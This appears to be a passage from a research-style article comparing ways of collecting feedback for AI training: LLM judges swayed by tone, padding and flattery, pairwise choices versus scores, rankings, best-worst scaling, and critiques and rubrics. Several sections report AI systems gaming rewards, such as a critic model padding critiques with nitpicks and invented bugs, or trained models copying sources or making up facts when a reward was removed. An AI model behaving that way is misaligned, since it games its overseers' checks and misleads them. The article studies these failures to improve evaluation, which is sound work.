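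The rewriting itself is a bigger concern. Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites are quite different, yet on average they flipped almost the same share of choices. One possible reason is that any rewrite made an answer read better, since the rewriting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was much stronger than most of the chatbots whose answers it edited. Testing neutral paraphrases by the same model would show how much of the 35% comes from rewriting alone.

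A rewrite can also make an answer worse. In one published example, a rule forbids the words "yes" and "no". The original answer about the Arctic climate complies, but the assertive version calls the region "no place for the faint of heart" and says that summer offers "NO REAL WARMTH". The team treats the two answers as equally compliant, so a tie counts in favor of scoring. On a strict reading, only the original complies, and a tie would be a mistake.

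*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a study in which six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals and rated whether each edit had made the answer better or worse. Three students rated each pair. Half the edits changed the answer's wordiness, and half changed its emotional tone.

### Trick answers and ordinary answers

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that which format works better depends on the answers being judged. The study used 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't. In one example, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists nine applications, including self-driving cars and fraud detection, but illustrates none of them. The study also used 358 pairs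 without deliberate traps.

| Judge | Trick pairs, choices | Trick pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, choices | Ordinary pairs, scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 52.4% | 88.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 93.9% | 90.2% |

The figures show how often the judge favored the answer that people had marked as better. On every row of trick pairs, the judge did better when it scored answers than when it chose between them, while the reverse was true on every row of ordinary pairs. The advantage of scoring on trick pairs fell from 16.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.9 for GPT-4o.

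Despite that 16-point lead, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores were barely better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. Its choices were worse than chance because the impressive answers misled it, so scoring only improved its verdicts from usually wrong to nearly random. GPT-4o's scores were right on 87.8% of trick pairs, which requires telling better answers from worse ones.

Rounding may explain much of why scores do worse than choices on ordinary answers. The scores in the table are averages weighted by the judge's probabilities, so they can be fractions and seldom tie. On MT-Bench, where the team used whole-number scores and people could also declare ties, GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time when choosing between answers and 52.3% when scoring them. That 17-point gap is far larger than the 3.7-point gap in the table, although the two sets of questions also differ.

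### Naming the flaw and choosing it anyway

Jeong and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. Of 100 explanations that ended in a wrong choice, 64 correctly described the chosen answer's flaws. In these cases the judge identified the flaws but gave them too little weight. Jeong and colleagues compare this to an interviewer choosing between two engineers who prefers the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills. Placing two answers side by side makes it obvious when one covers more ground, and this can outweigh its failure to follow an instruction.

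Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyze each answer without seeing the other, then use both analyses to choose between them. On the question about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 Turbo had chosen the long list for its breadth. When it analyzed the list alone, it wrote that the user had asked for one example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner. A judge that sees only one answer can compare it only with the instruction. The crowd workers who rated single answers for Bansal and colleagues also seemed to compare each answer with the instruction.

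PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on trick pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the judges instead wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in view, accuracy reached only 37.6% and 68.7%, so most of the gain came from reading the answers separately. GPT-4o gained 0.3 points either way. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini each lost about three points.

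A similar procedure clearly lowered newer judges' agreement with people. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 assess each answer separately and then choose a winner from the two written assessments alone. On 1,500 ordinary pairs, agreement fell from 75.3% to 67.3% for Claude and from 75.8% to 69.2% for GPT-5. For Claude, the procedure also used more than five times as much text. A judge assessing one answer can't know which details will distinguish it from the other, and here it couldn't reread the answers before choosing. When the judges listed their evidence and chose in a single step, with both answers in view, agreement stayed at about 76%. Separate reasoning therefore seems most useful for weaker judges and misleading answers, and the judge should still see both answers when it decides.

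### Planted shortcuts in 2026

Newer judges resist some shortcuts much better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and other current models on pairwise choices. They sent the original prompts twice and used the difference as a baseline:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by repetition

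If padding changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the excess is 8%. By this measure, answer order hardly affects the 2026 language models any more, but padding and emotional tone still do.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost far less to run. These were more easily swayed. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. An angry solution to a math problem may deserve some penalty, but not one that large.

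The evidence on length is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had almost no length bias on MT-Bench, but warns against generalizing from one prompt and one way of measuring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found large differences between model families when the experimenters added padding to answers. Three judges clearly preferred the padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the same study compared complete answers with truncated ones, every judge preferred the complete answer 88–100% of the time. This second test was needed to show that the Claude model, which resisted padding, still took content into account.

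The closest recent parallel to Tripathi and colleagues' side-by-side test of the two formats uses recorded speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six judges of speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made a recording six decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare recordings favored the louder one, by 58% to 42% on average. As with text, the shortcut showed up in comparisons but was hidden in the scores, which mostly showed no clear preference. One judge that chose the louder clips gave both versions identical scores. The judges' written reasons rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, so they were little help in spotting the shortcut.

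### Accurate or only blunt?

A low flip rate can mean that style doesn't affect judgments in that format, or that the format doesn't register any small differences, as with whole-number ratings in the earlier rounding example.

Psychologists separate the two possibilities with signal detection theory, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies to language models. It distinguishes an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from noise, from the threshold at which the observer reports one. A standard measure of sensitivity is

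d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. For a judge, a hit is picking the better of two answers, and a false alarm is picking a winner when the answers are equally good. A higher threshold lowers both rates and can leave d′ where it was.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like such a shift without a change of format. A Qwen model judged pairs of answers written to meet a checklist of five requirements. When two differently worded answers met the same requirements, it still picked a winner 25.8% of the time. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero, but it also led the judge to call ties when one answer met one more requirement, so its success at spotting the better answer fell from 94% to 50%. The rates under the original prompt give a d′ of about 2.2. Zero has no z-value,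 but if the true false-alarm rate under the strict prompt was 1%, d′ was 2.3. The strict prompt made the judge more cautious, with little sign that it became better at telling the answers apart. The strict test was small, so a real change in sensitivity remains possible.

The same may happen when a judge switches from choices to scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Its scores tied in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, compared with 3.9% for its choices. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, the reference ratings favored one answer. When GPT-5 was asked to choose between those answers, it nearly always picked a winner, and it agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. So it could detect many differences that its scores missed. When its scores did differ, they were no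 more accurate than its choices. They agreed with the reference in 75.2% of those pairs, while its choices agreed in 81.1% of a larger set that included many close calls.

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) reversed Tripathi and colleagues' experiment by planting a real error while keeping style as similar as possible. The researchers wrote 403 long conversations and two replies to each, one of which misused what the user had said. For instance, a user first wants something online only, later prefers a mix of online and in person, and gets a reply based on the old wish. The sound reply came out ahead in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9% under absolute scoring, but won 89.0% under pairwise choice.

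These scores often tied, but they put only about 1% of pairs in the wrong order. When the scores differed, they were right 98% of the time. Breaking the ties by coin toss brings scoring to 81% correct and cuts the lead of pairwise choices from 26 points to 8.

Rounding can't explain every disagreement between the formats. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had AI judges evaluate videos of robots at work and answers to questions about the videos. In about 20% of the pairs in their training data, one item scored higher but the other was chosen in a direct comparison. They checked four judges against human experts, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and all four judges' choices matched the experts' rankings better than their scores did.

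Scores have a low flip rate partly because the scale is coarse. Tripathi and colleagues' test with broken rules shows that this isn't the only reason, because the scores still penalized a broken rule when an assertive tone misled the pairwise choices. But one broken rule out of three is a large fault, and a coarse scale would record it while missing the effect of tone. The test included no real differences as small as the planted ones.

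### What a fair test would need

A fair test would make two edits to the same answer, one cosmetic and one a real improvement of similar size. For the Eiffel Tower question, one edit might add a compliment and the other might correct a minor date. Suppose the compliment changes 35% of choices and 9% of scores. If the correction changes 70% of choices and 18% of scores, scoring is just less sensitive, since each edit changes scores about a quarter as often as choices. If the correction instead changes 60% of scores, scoring is more accurate.

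It is hard to match the edits in size. Counting changed words isn't enough, because changing one digit can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. Experts who don't know the purpose of the test could rate how noticeable each edit is. Testing several sizes of each kind of edit would show how the judge's verdicts vary with size. Neutral paraphrases and repeated prompts would provide the baseline.

Another approach is to make choices and scores tie equally often. The experimenter could count a choice as a win only when the judge's probability is well above 50%, and raise that threshold until the tie rates match. If choices still favored the assertive answers more often than scores did, the difference in tie rates could no longer be the reason. Tripathi and colleagues already recorded the probabilities needed for this test.

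### From AI judges to people

People take some of the same shortcuts as AI judges, but not always to the same degree. Huo and colleagues had 15 listeners compare some of the recordings. The listeners favored the louder clip 61% of the time, about as often as the AI judges did. But when two sentences had the same meaning, the AI judges chose the more elaborate one 71% of the time and the listeners only 55%. The AI judges also slightly preferred a happy voice to a neutral one, while the listeners preferred the neutral voice.

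AI judges can also miss errors that people notice. In the study of misused personal information, human annotators recognized 94.4% of the replies that neglected something relevant about the user, while the best AI judge recognized 63.9%. Good overall agreement with people doesn't rule out such gaps. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that judges differ in what they favor, including whether they prefer longer answers, and warns that a single accuracy figure can hide these differences.

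The comparison between formats may carry over to people even less well. The listeners only compared recordings, so their choices can't show whether scoring would have protected them. One of the main weaknesses of absolute ratings is that some people on a panel are stricter than others, but a single AI judge probably applies much the same standard to every answer. Experiments with AI judges may therefore make scoring look better than it would be with a panel of people.

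## Experiments on rankings and on choosing the best of several

The AI judges in the rewriting experiments saw one or two answers at a time. A judge can also rank a whole list, which produces comparisons quickly. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Comparing nine answers two at a time would take 72 readings, because each answer appears in eight pairs.

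OpenAI sped up data collection for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, by having contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The dataset had 33,000 prompts, which would give about 200,000 pairs even with only four answers each.

### Why 36 pairs are not 36 verdicts

Some of the pairwise comparisons in a ranking follow from others. If a judge ranks the fuller answer about the Eiffel Tower above the plain one, and the plain one above the flattering one, the fuller answer must also rank above the flattering one. Four answers form six pairs, and six independent choices could turn out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 possible orders. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs but can hold only about as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no choices.

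One mistake in a ranking can also affect several pairs. If a rater puts the worst of nine answers first because it contains a compliment, eight pairs come out wrong for the same reason. Anyone who counted those pairs separately would mistake one judgment for eight independent judgments in favor of compliments.

OpenAI ran into this problem during training. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it did well on the training pairs and worse on new ones. Each of nine answers appeared in eight pairs, so the model could adjust to the same answer eight times. The team then processed each list as a unit, with one adjustment for all its pairs:

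list loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log σ(r_higher − r_lower)

Dividing by the number of pairs gives a list of nine answers the same weight as a list of four. The program also scores each answer only once, which saves computation. The overfitting stopped, and the model predicted new comparisons much better.

The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time when ranking, the same rate as researchers who compared summaries in an earlier project. The two tasks were quite different, but ranking didn't obviously make the contractors inconsistent.

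### The Plackett–Luce model and near-copies

OpenAI's loss breaks a ranking into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model, which fills one place at a time, instead gives a probability for the whole order:

P(A, then B, then C, then D) = e^(w_A) / (e^(w_A) + e^(w_B) + e^(w_C) + e^(w_D)) × e^(w_B) / (e^(w_B) + e^(w_C) + e^(w_D)) × e^(w_C) / (e^(w_C) + e^(w_D))

Suppose the fuller, plain, flattering and bad answers have qualities of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The three factors are then 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, which multiply to give the careful judge's order a probability of 31%. A random order would match it 4% of the time.

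The model assumes that adding an option doesn't change the odds between two others. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this an axiom in 1959. Here the fuller answer is 2.7 times as likely as the plain one to come first, whether or not the other two are on the list.

The assumption fails when two answers are nearly identical. Suppose half the judges prefer the plain answer and half the flattering one, and someone adds a second flattering answer with almost the same wording. To keep the odds even, the model has to give each answer a third of the first places. But the judges who liked the plain answer will still pick it, while the others split between the two copies, so the plain answer gets 50% and each copy gets 25%. A reward model fitted to these first choices would score the plain answer 0.69 higher than either copy, although the judges as a group have no preference between plain and flattering.

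An answer can therefore gain by being different from the others. This can realistically happen when one model writes all the answers, since it may well produce three similar ones and an odd one. Full rankings reduce the problem if the developer breaks them into pairs. Judges who like flattery rank both flattering copies above the plain answer, so the plain answer still wins only half its pairs.

### Naming only the best and the worst

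In best-worst scaling, the judge sees a few items, usually four, and names only the best and the worst. Suppose the items are a fuller answer, a plain one, a flattering one and a bad one, and the judge names the fuller answer best and the bad one worst. The fuller answer then beats the other three, and the plain and flattering answers both beat the bad one, so two decisions settle five of the six pairs.

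The missing pair is the plain answer and the flattering one, where the rater would have to weigh a compliment against the right year. A compliment affects the result only if it moves an answer into first place or out of last place. The same is true of a correct date, so the format loses some real differences between answers along with the shortcut.

With more sets, each item gets a score:

score = (times named best − times named worst) / times shown

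An answer that appears in eight sets and is best in four and worst in one scores 0.375. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* describes designs that score 50 items in 50 trials, whereas comparing every pair would take 1,225. (Nobody has to compare every pair, so the real saving is smaller.)

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the ratings, 20 workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, each term appeared in eight sets of four, and ten workers judged each set. Each method used about 64,000 annotations.

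The researchers measured reliability by correlating the rankings from two random halves of each method's annotations.

| Terms | Number | Best-worst reliability | Rating reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negating word | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negating word, such as "nothing wrong" | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

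Best-worst scaling was more reliable than ratings in every group, and the gap was largest for phrases that are hard to place on a scale. It reached a reliability of 0.95 with about 10,000 annotations in each half, while ratings needed about 32,000. When the same worker rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

A best-worst annotation takes more work than a rating, however, because it covers four terms. With equal numbers of annotations, workers looked at each term 80 times in the best-worst format and 20 times in the rating format. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, cite an estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. If that ratio held here, 30% of the best-worst annotations would take 1.35 times as long as the full set of ratings, and the saving would disappear. The estimate comes from a different task,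 so it may not apply here.

Han and colleagues' own experiments also support using simpler methods for large collections. The researchers built a sorting procedure in which workers repeatedly name the best and worst of four product reviews. One good and one bad review serve as markers, and each round divides the collection into reviews above, between and below them. Three rounds produce 27 ordered groups. The procedure worked but cost too much to use at scale. On 100 reviews with ten ratings each, ratings from a seven-point scale and from a slider both correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. Han and colleagues recommend the slider.

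Best-worst scaling does not guarantee high reliability. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) used it to judge how closely sentences in African and Asian languages are related, and reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across datasets.

### More reliable, or closer to length?

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had no true sentiment scores to check against. In *When is best-worst best?*, Hollis and Westbury (2018) used an outside standard, the time people took to recognize a word. They collected best-worst judgments of about 1,000 words and tested how well the scores predicted other people's recognition times. When the judgments were about the age at which people learn a word, best-worst scores explained 44% of the variation in these times, compared with 35% for direct estimates of the age.

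The comparison is slightly biased toward best-worst scaling, because the researchers picked the scoring formula that best matched recognition times, though they report that the formulas hardly differed. For pleasantness, best-worst scaling did better with up to four trials per word, and ratings did better with 16.

The best-worst scores for age also followed word length more closely, with a correlation of 0.50 against 0.44 for direct estimates. Raters may have used length as a shortcut, since a long word looks like one that children learn late, or best-worst scaling may have better captured a true relationship, since children do learn short words earlier. Hollis and Westbury compared both sets of scores with four sources on when children know or encounter words. The two sets did equally well, even after the researchers removed the effect of length, so the result supports neither explanation.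 The lawyers' preference for longer answers is ambiguous in the same way.

Like other comparisons, best-worst scores don't show how high or low the whole list rates. *Taboo language across the globe*, a study of offensive words, therefore included ordinary words in its list.

### Careless ordering in the middle

People seem to know what they like most and least better than what they would rank in the middle. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had 101 people rank ten life values, such as security and tradition, then rank them again within minutes. Another 100 people completed a best-worst task twice.

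Agreement between the two attempts, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.47 for rankings and 0.69 for best-worst scaling. Some participants saw different descriptions the second time, such as "benevolence" instead of "helpful, honest, forgiving". Among those who saw the same descriptions, agreement was 0.55 for rankings and 0.82 for best-worst scaling.

The item in sixth place changed 81% of the time, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last. Random shuffling would change it 90% of the time. Many of these moves may have been small, but the exact middle positions meant little.

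Part of the advantage of best-worst scaling comes from collecting more data. Each value appeared in six sets, and the task took 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for ranking. The format also let people express indifference. They left an average of 2.3 of the ten values unpicked as best or worst, while in a ranking they had to put those values in some order.

The loss OpenAI used gives the pair of answers ranked fifth and sixth the same weight as the pair ranked first and last. Whether this does harm depends on how judges order answers they don't care about. If they order them at random, the middle pairs work like the random-winner ties that Moya and colleagues recommend, and teach the reward model that the differences between those answers don't matter. If tired judges put longer answers higher, the same pairs teach it the shortcut of favoring length. Judges who leave the middle answers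 in the order they appeared on the screen do no harm if software shuffled the list, but shuffling doesn't stop judges from favoring longer answers.

### Decoys

Adding a third option can also change how people choose between the other two. *Deviations of rational choice* recounts an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. When another group could also choose a plain pen, only 2% chose it, but the nice pen's share rose to 46%. Under Luce's axiom, it should have fallen to about 35%.

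Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and the plain pen is a decoy. Something similar could happen when a list contains a short explanation, a long one of equal merit, and a copy of the long one with a paragraph missing. The complete version may look thorough next to the incomplete copy. Models often produce such near-copies, so a decoy could appear without anyone adding it deliberately.

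The attraction effect proved hard to reproduce with realistic options. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at hotel rooms or chose between films, among other things. None showed the effect. Sometimes the decoy seemed to hurt the option it resembled. For example, adding a bottled water with an unappetizing name lowered the share of a similar water from 70% to 52%. The team also failed to replicate five earlier studies that had found the effect with realistic options.

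The effect did appear when the options were described with numbers. People chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. Adding a slightly worse version of the risky bet doubled that bet's share of choices from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the chances instead, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. In a second pair of bets, the share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

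*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts and finds that pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller. In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson replied that such failures are unsurprising when people have stronger reasons for their choice or don't notice that the decoy is inferior. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that the experiments had studied only people who were nearly indifferent between the main options.

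Averages can also hide opposite effects in different people. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the option favored by the decoy 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Seven people differed reliably from 50%, and about two of them moved away from the favored option. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* suggests that results conflict because a decoy works only if it is clearly worse than one option but not the other.

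Chatbot answers are prose, without a number for each quality, so decoys probably have a small effect on the people who judge them. The risk is greatest when the main answers are close, and the effect could go in either direction.

### Reversals and cycles among AI judges

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a third answer changes an AI judge's ranking of two others. Two Llama 3 models ranked answers A, B and C, and then A, B and D, with A and B presented in the same positions both times. A reversal means that replacing C with D changed which of A and B ranked higher.

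| Judge | Reversals, changed answer last | Reversals, changed answer first | Cycles in pairwise choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% | 7.6% |

The figures are for overall quality. Reversals and cycles were slightly less common when the judges considered only how well the answers followed instructions.

A judge that ordered A and B at random would reverse them half the time, so both models were fairly consistent. Some reversals may be noise, like the changes Yagubyan found when judges repeated a comparison, but the list test had no baseline for estimating how many. Noise alone doesn't easily explain why reversals were more common when the changed answer came first. The judge may use the first answer as a standard for the rest, or it may be less consistent about answers further down.

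The test doesn't measure a simple preference for the top of the list, because A and B kept their places when D replaced C, and a fixed bonus for any place would have affected both rankings equally. For pairs, Tripathi and colleagues excluded GPT models because of their strong position bias, while Lukassen and colleagues found that order hardly affects the language models of 2026. Lukassen and colleagues' result may not extend to long lists, which are also harder to check because a list of four has 24 possible orders and a pair has only two. Four rotations put every answer in every place once, but they don't vary which answers are neighbors in the cycle.

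A cycle occurs when a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. A judge that always added the same bonus for length or flattery would produce none, because each answer would have a fixed total score. Apart from noise, cycles therefore suggest that the judge uses different criteria for different pairs. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone, and C to A for detail.

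Because a ranking can't contain a cycle, it makes a judge whose criteria shift look more consistent than they are.

### Flattery in a list

There is little evidence on how listwise feedback affects sycophancy. Tripathi and colleagues tested flattery only with pairwise comparisons and single scores, and the experiments on best-worst scaling used words, reviews and life values rather than answers that flatter a user or agree with a false claim.

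Suppose that quality and the bonus from flattery vary independently between answers, both following a normal curve, with standard deviations of 1 point for quality and 0.5 for the bonus. Suppose also that a noise-free judge picks the answer with the highest total.

| Answers in the list | Winner's quality above average | Winner's flattery bonus above average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
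| 4 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

On these assumptions, choosing from a longer list of answers yields a winner that is both better and more flattering. The gains in quality and flattery stay in a ratio of four to one, so a longer list doesn't make the choice depend any more on quality relative to flattery.

Real judges could do better or worse than this. Suppose a user believes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, and eight of nine answers repeat that date while the ninth corrects it. A judge who knows the history will notice the correction, but one who doesn't may take the other eight answers as evidence that it is wrong. That could not happen if the judge saw only one answer of each kind.

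## Experiments on critiques and rubrics

A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons but doesn't explain any of them. Critiques and rubrics record the reasons, but training requires numbers or examples, so someone has to convert the text first.

### From words to a training signal

One way to use a critique is to revise the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022) gives the example of a summary that places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision adds "in the video game Minecraft" and changes little else. A developer can train a model to imitate the revision or to prefer it to the original.

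A critique can also influence a later judgment. A person may read one before rating an answer, and a generative reward model writes its own critique before scoring the answer.

The third option is to turn the critique into criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and calculate

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

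The careful judge's critique of the flattering answer about the Eiffel Tower was "Gives the year building began. The compliment adds nothing." This critique suggests three criteria. The weights below are the ones Gunjal and colleagues use for essential criteria (1.0), faults to avoid (0.9) and optional extras (0.3).

| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Flattering answer | Flattering answer with the right year |
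| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives 1889 as the opening year | 1.0 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Contains no compliments | 0.9 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Says that building began in 1887 | 0.3 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Reward | | 0.86 | 0 | 0.45 |

The reward now distinguishes a wrong year from a compliment, which a pairwise verdict can't do. But the plain answer loses points for omitting something the user didn't ask for. An answer that meets all three criteria but places the tower in Lyon still gets the full reward of 1, because no criterion mentions the city.

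### Helping people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to imitate human critiques of summaries. They then asked people to list the flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques on the screen. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose.

People who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. They found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the complaints made with critiques valid, and 73% of those made without. Valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

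The critiques seem to have made people better at spotting flaws. The share of valid complaints hardly changed, whereas it would probably have fallen if the critiques had only made people quicker to complain. The critiques also lowered the average rating for summaries written by the model from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Most of the model's critiques concerned something missing from the summary, and revisions that follow such critiques will tend to be longer. The largest models improved their own summaries using critiques, but having a model write eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked just as well.

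### Bugs found and bugs invented

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from people's ratings of its critiques. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated four critiques of the altered code from 1 to 7, both overall and on points such as whether the critique caught the bug and whether it invented problems. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic against it. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that had found it from one that only sounded expert.

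Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The human critics came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the human critics did worse mainly because they made fewer comments.

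A critic can also game its reward by making more comments. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of identifying the real bug and a 30% chance of being false or trivial, independently of the others. A critique with five comments then has a 67% chance of catching the bug and an 83% chance of containing at least one false or trivial comment. A rater who mostly cares whether the critique caught the bug will prefer it to a critique with one comment.

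CriticGPT showed the same trade-off. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total of predicted rating and an adjustable bonus for each problem it raised. A larger bonus made the critiques more complete but also led to more nitpicks and invented bugs. They don't know which setting would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones, often by deleting comments.

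The critic also found errors outside code that people had missed. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only the answers it had flagged.

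OpenAI didn't test whether an assistant trained with critics' help would write better code. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases into the labels. This could happen if a critic invented a bug and every contractor read the same critique.

### Lenient critics and lucky verdicts

Critics can also be too lenient. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that checks its own reasoning as it works. At first, the model marked only 4% of its answers as wrong, when 27% were. Rewarding it for accurate critiques raised a combined measure of how well it recognized right and wrong answers from 34.3% to 56.1%. A reward for accuracy also penalizes a critic that calls a correct answer wrong, so it discourages the nitpicking that a reward for finding faults would have encouraged.

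It is harder to check the reasons in a critique. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a generative reward model choosing between two answers can pick the right one for bad reasons. If training rewards only the verdict, it reinforces the bad reasons too. Their remedy starts with 12,000 examples that include human critiques. From these, a second model learns to list the points that a good critique should cover, and it then grades the reward model's critiques:

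critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that covers four of five points correctly scores 0.89 if it leaves out the fifth and 0.80 if it gets the fifth wrong. The critique earns this credit only when the verdict is also right. On seven benchmarks, reward models trained this way did better than ones trained on verdicts alone. The formula counts only the listed points, though, so a critic can invent an unrelated fault without lowering this score.

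### Marking the faulty passage

A judge can also point to the faulty words. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark irrelevant or repetitive passages and false statements in answers to factual questions, and note whether anything was missing. They trained one reward model for each of these three kinds of error. The models for irrelevant or repetitive passages and for false statements gave +1 or −1 after each part of an answer, so a false second sentence lowered the reward at that point without changing the first sentence's reward.

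For comparison, the same group of workers also chose between answers in pairs. Marking one answer in detail and comparing four answers in all six possible pairs each took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

The team trained a small language model on each kind of feedback, and people then compared the models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained on marked errors gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases, gave the less complete one in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. It also made fewer factual errors. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Training on pairwise choices also reduced factual errors, but it made the answers more repetitive or irrelevant than before.

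Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time, which shows what happens when feedback omits a quality:

| Reward removed | What the trained model did |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance | Copied long passages from the source texts, making answers about 75% longer |
| Factual accuracy | Answered directly without using the sources, and made up many facts |
| Completeness | Gave short, accurate answers that left out relevant information |

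Each criterion had discouraged a shortcut that the others encouraged. Copying from the sources, for example, is a good way to be accurate and complete. A rubric therefore needs criteria that penalize the shortcuts its other criteria reward.

### Critiques that guide an edit

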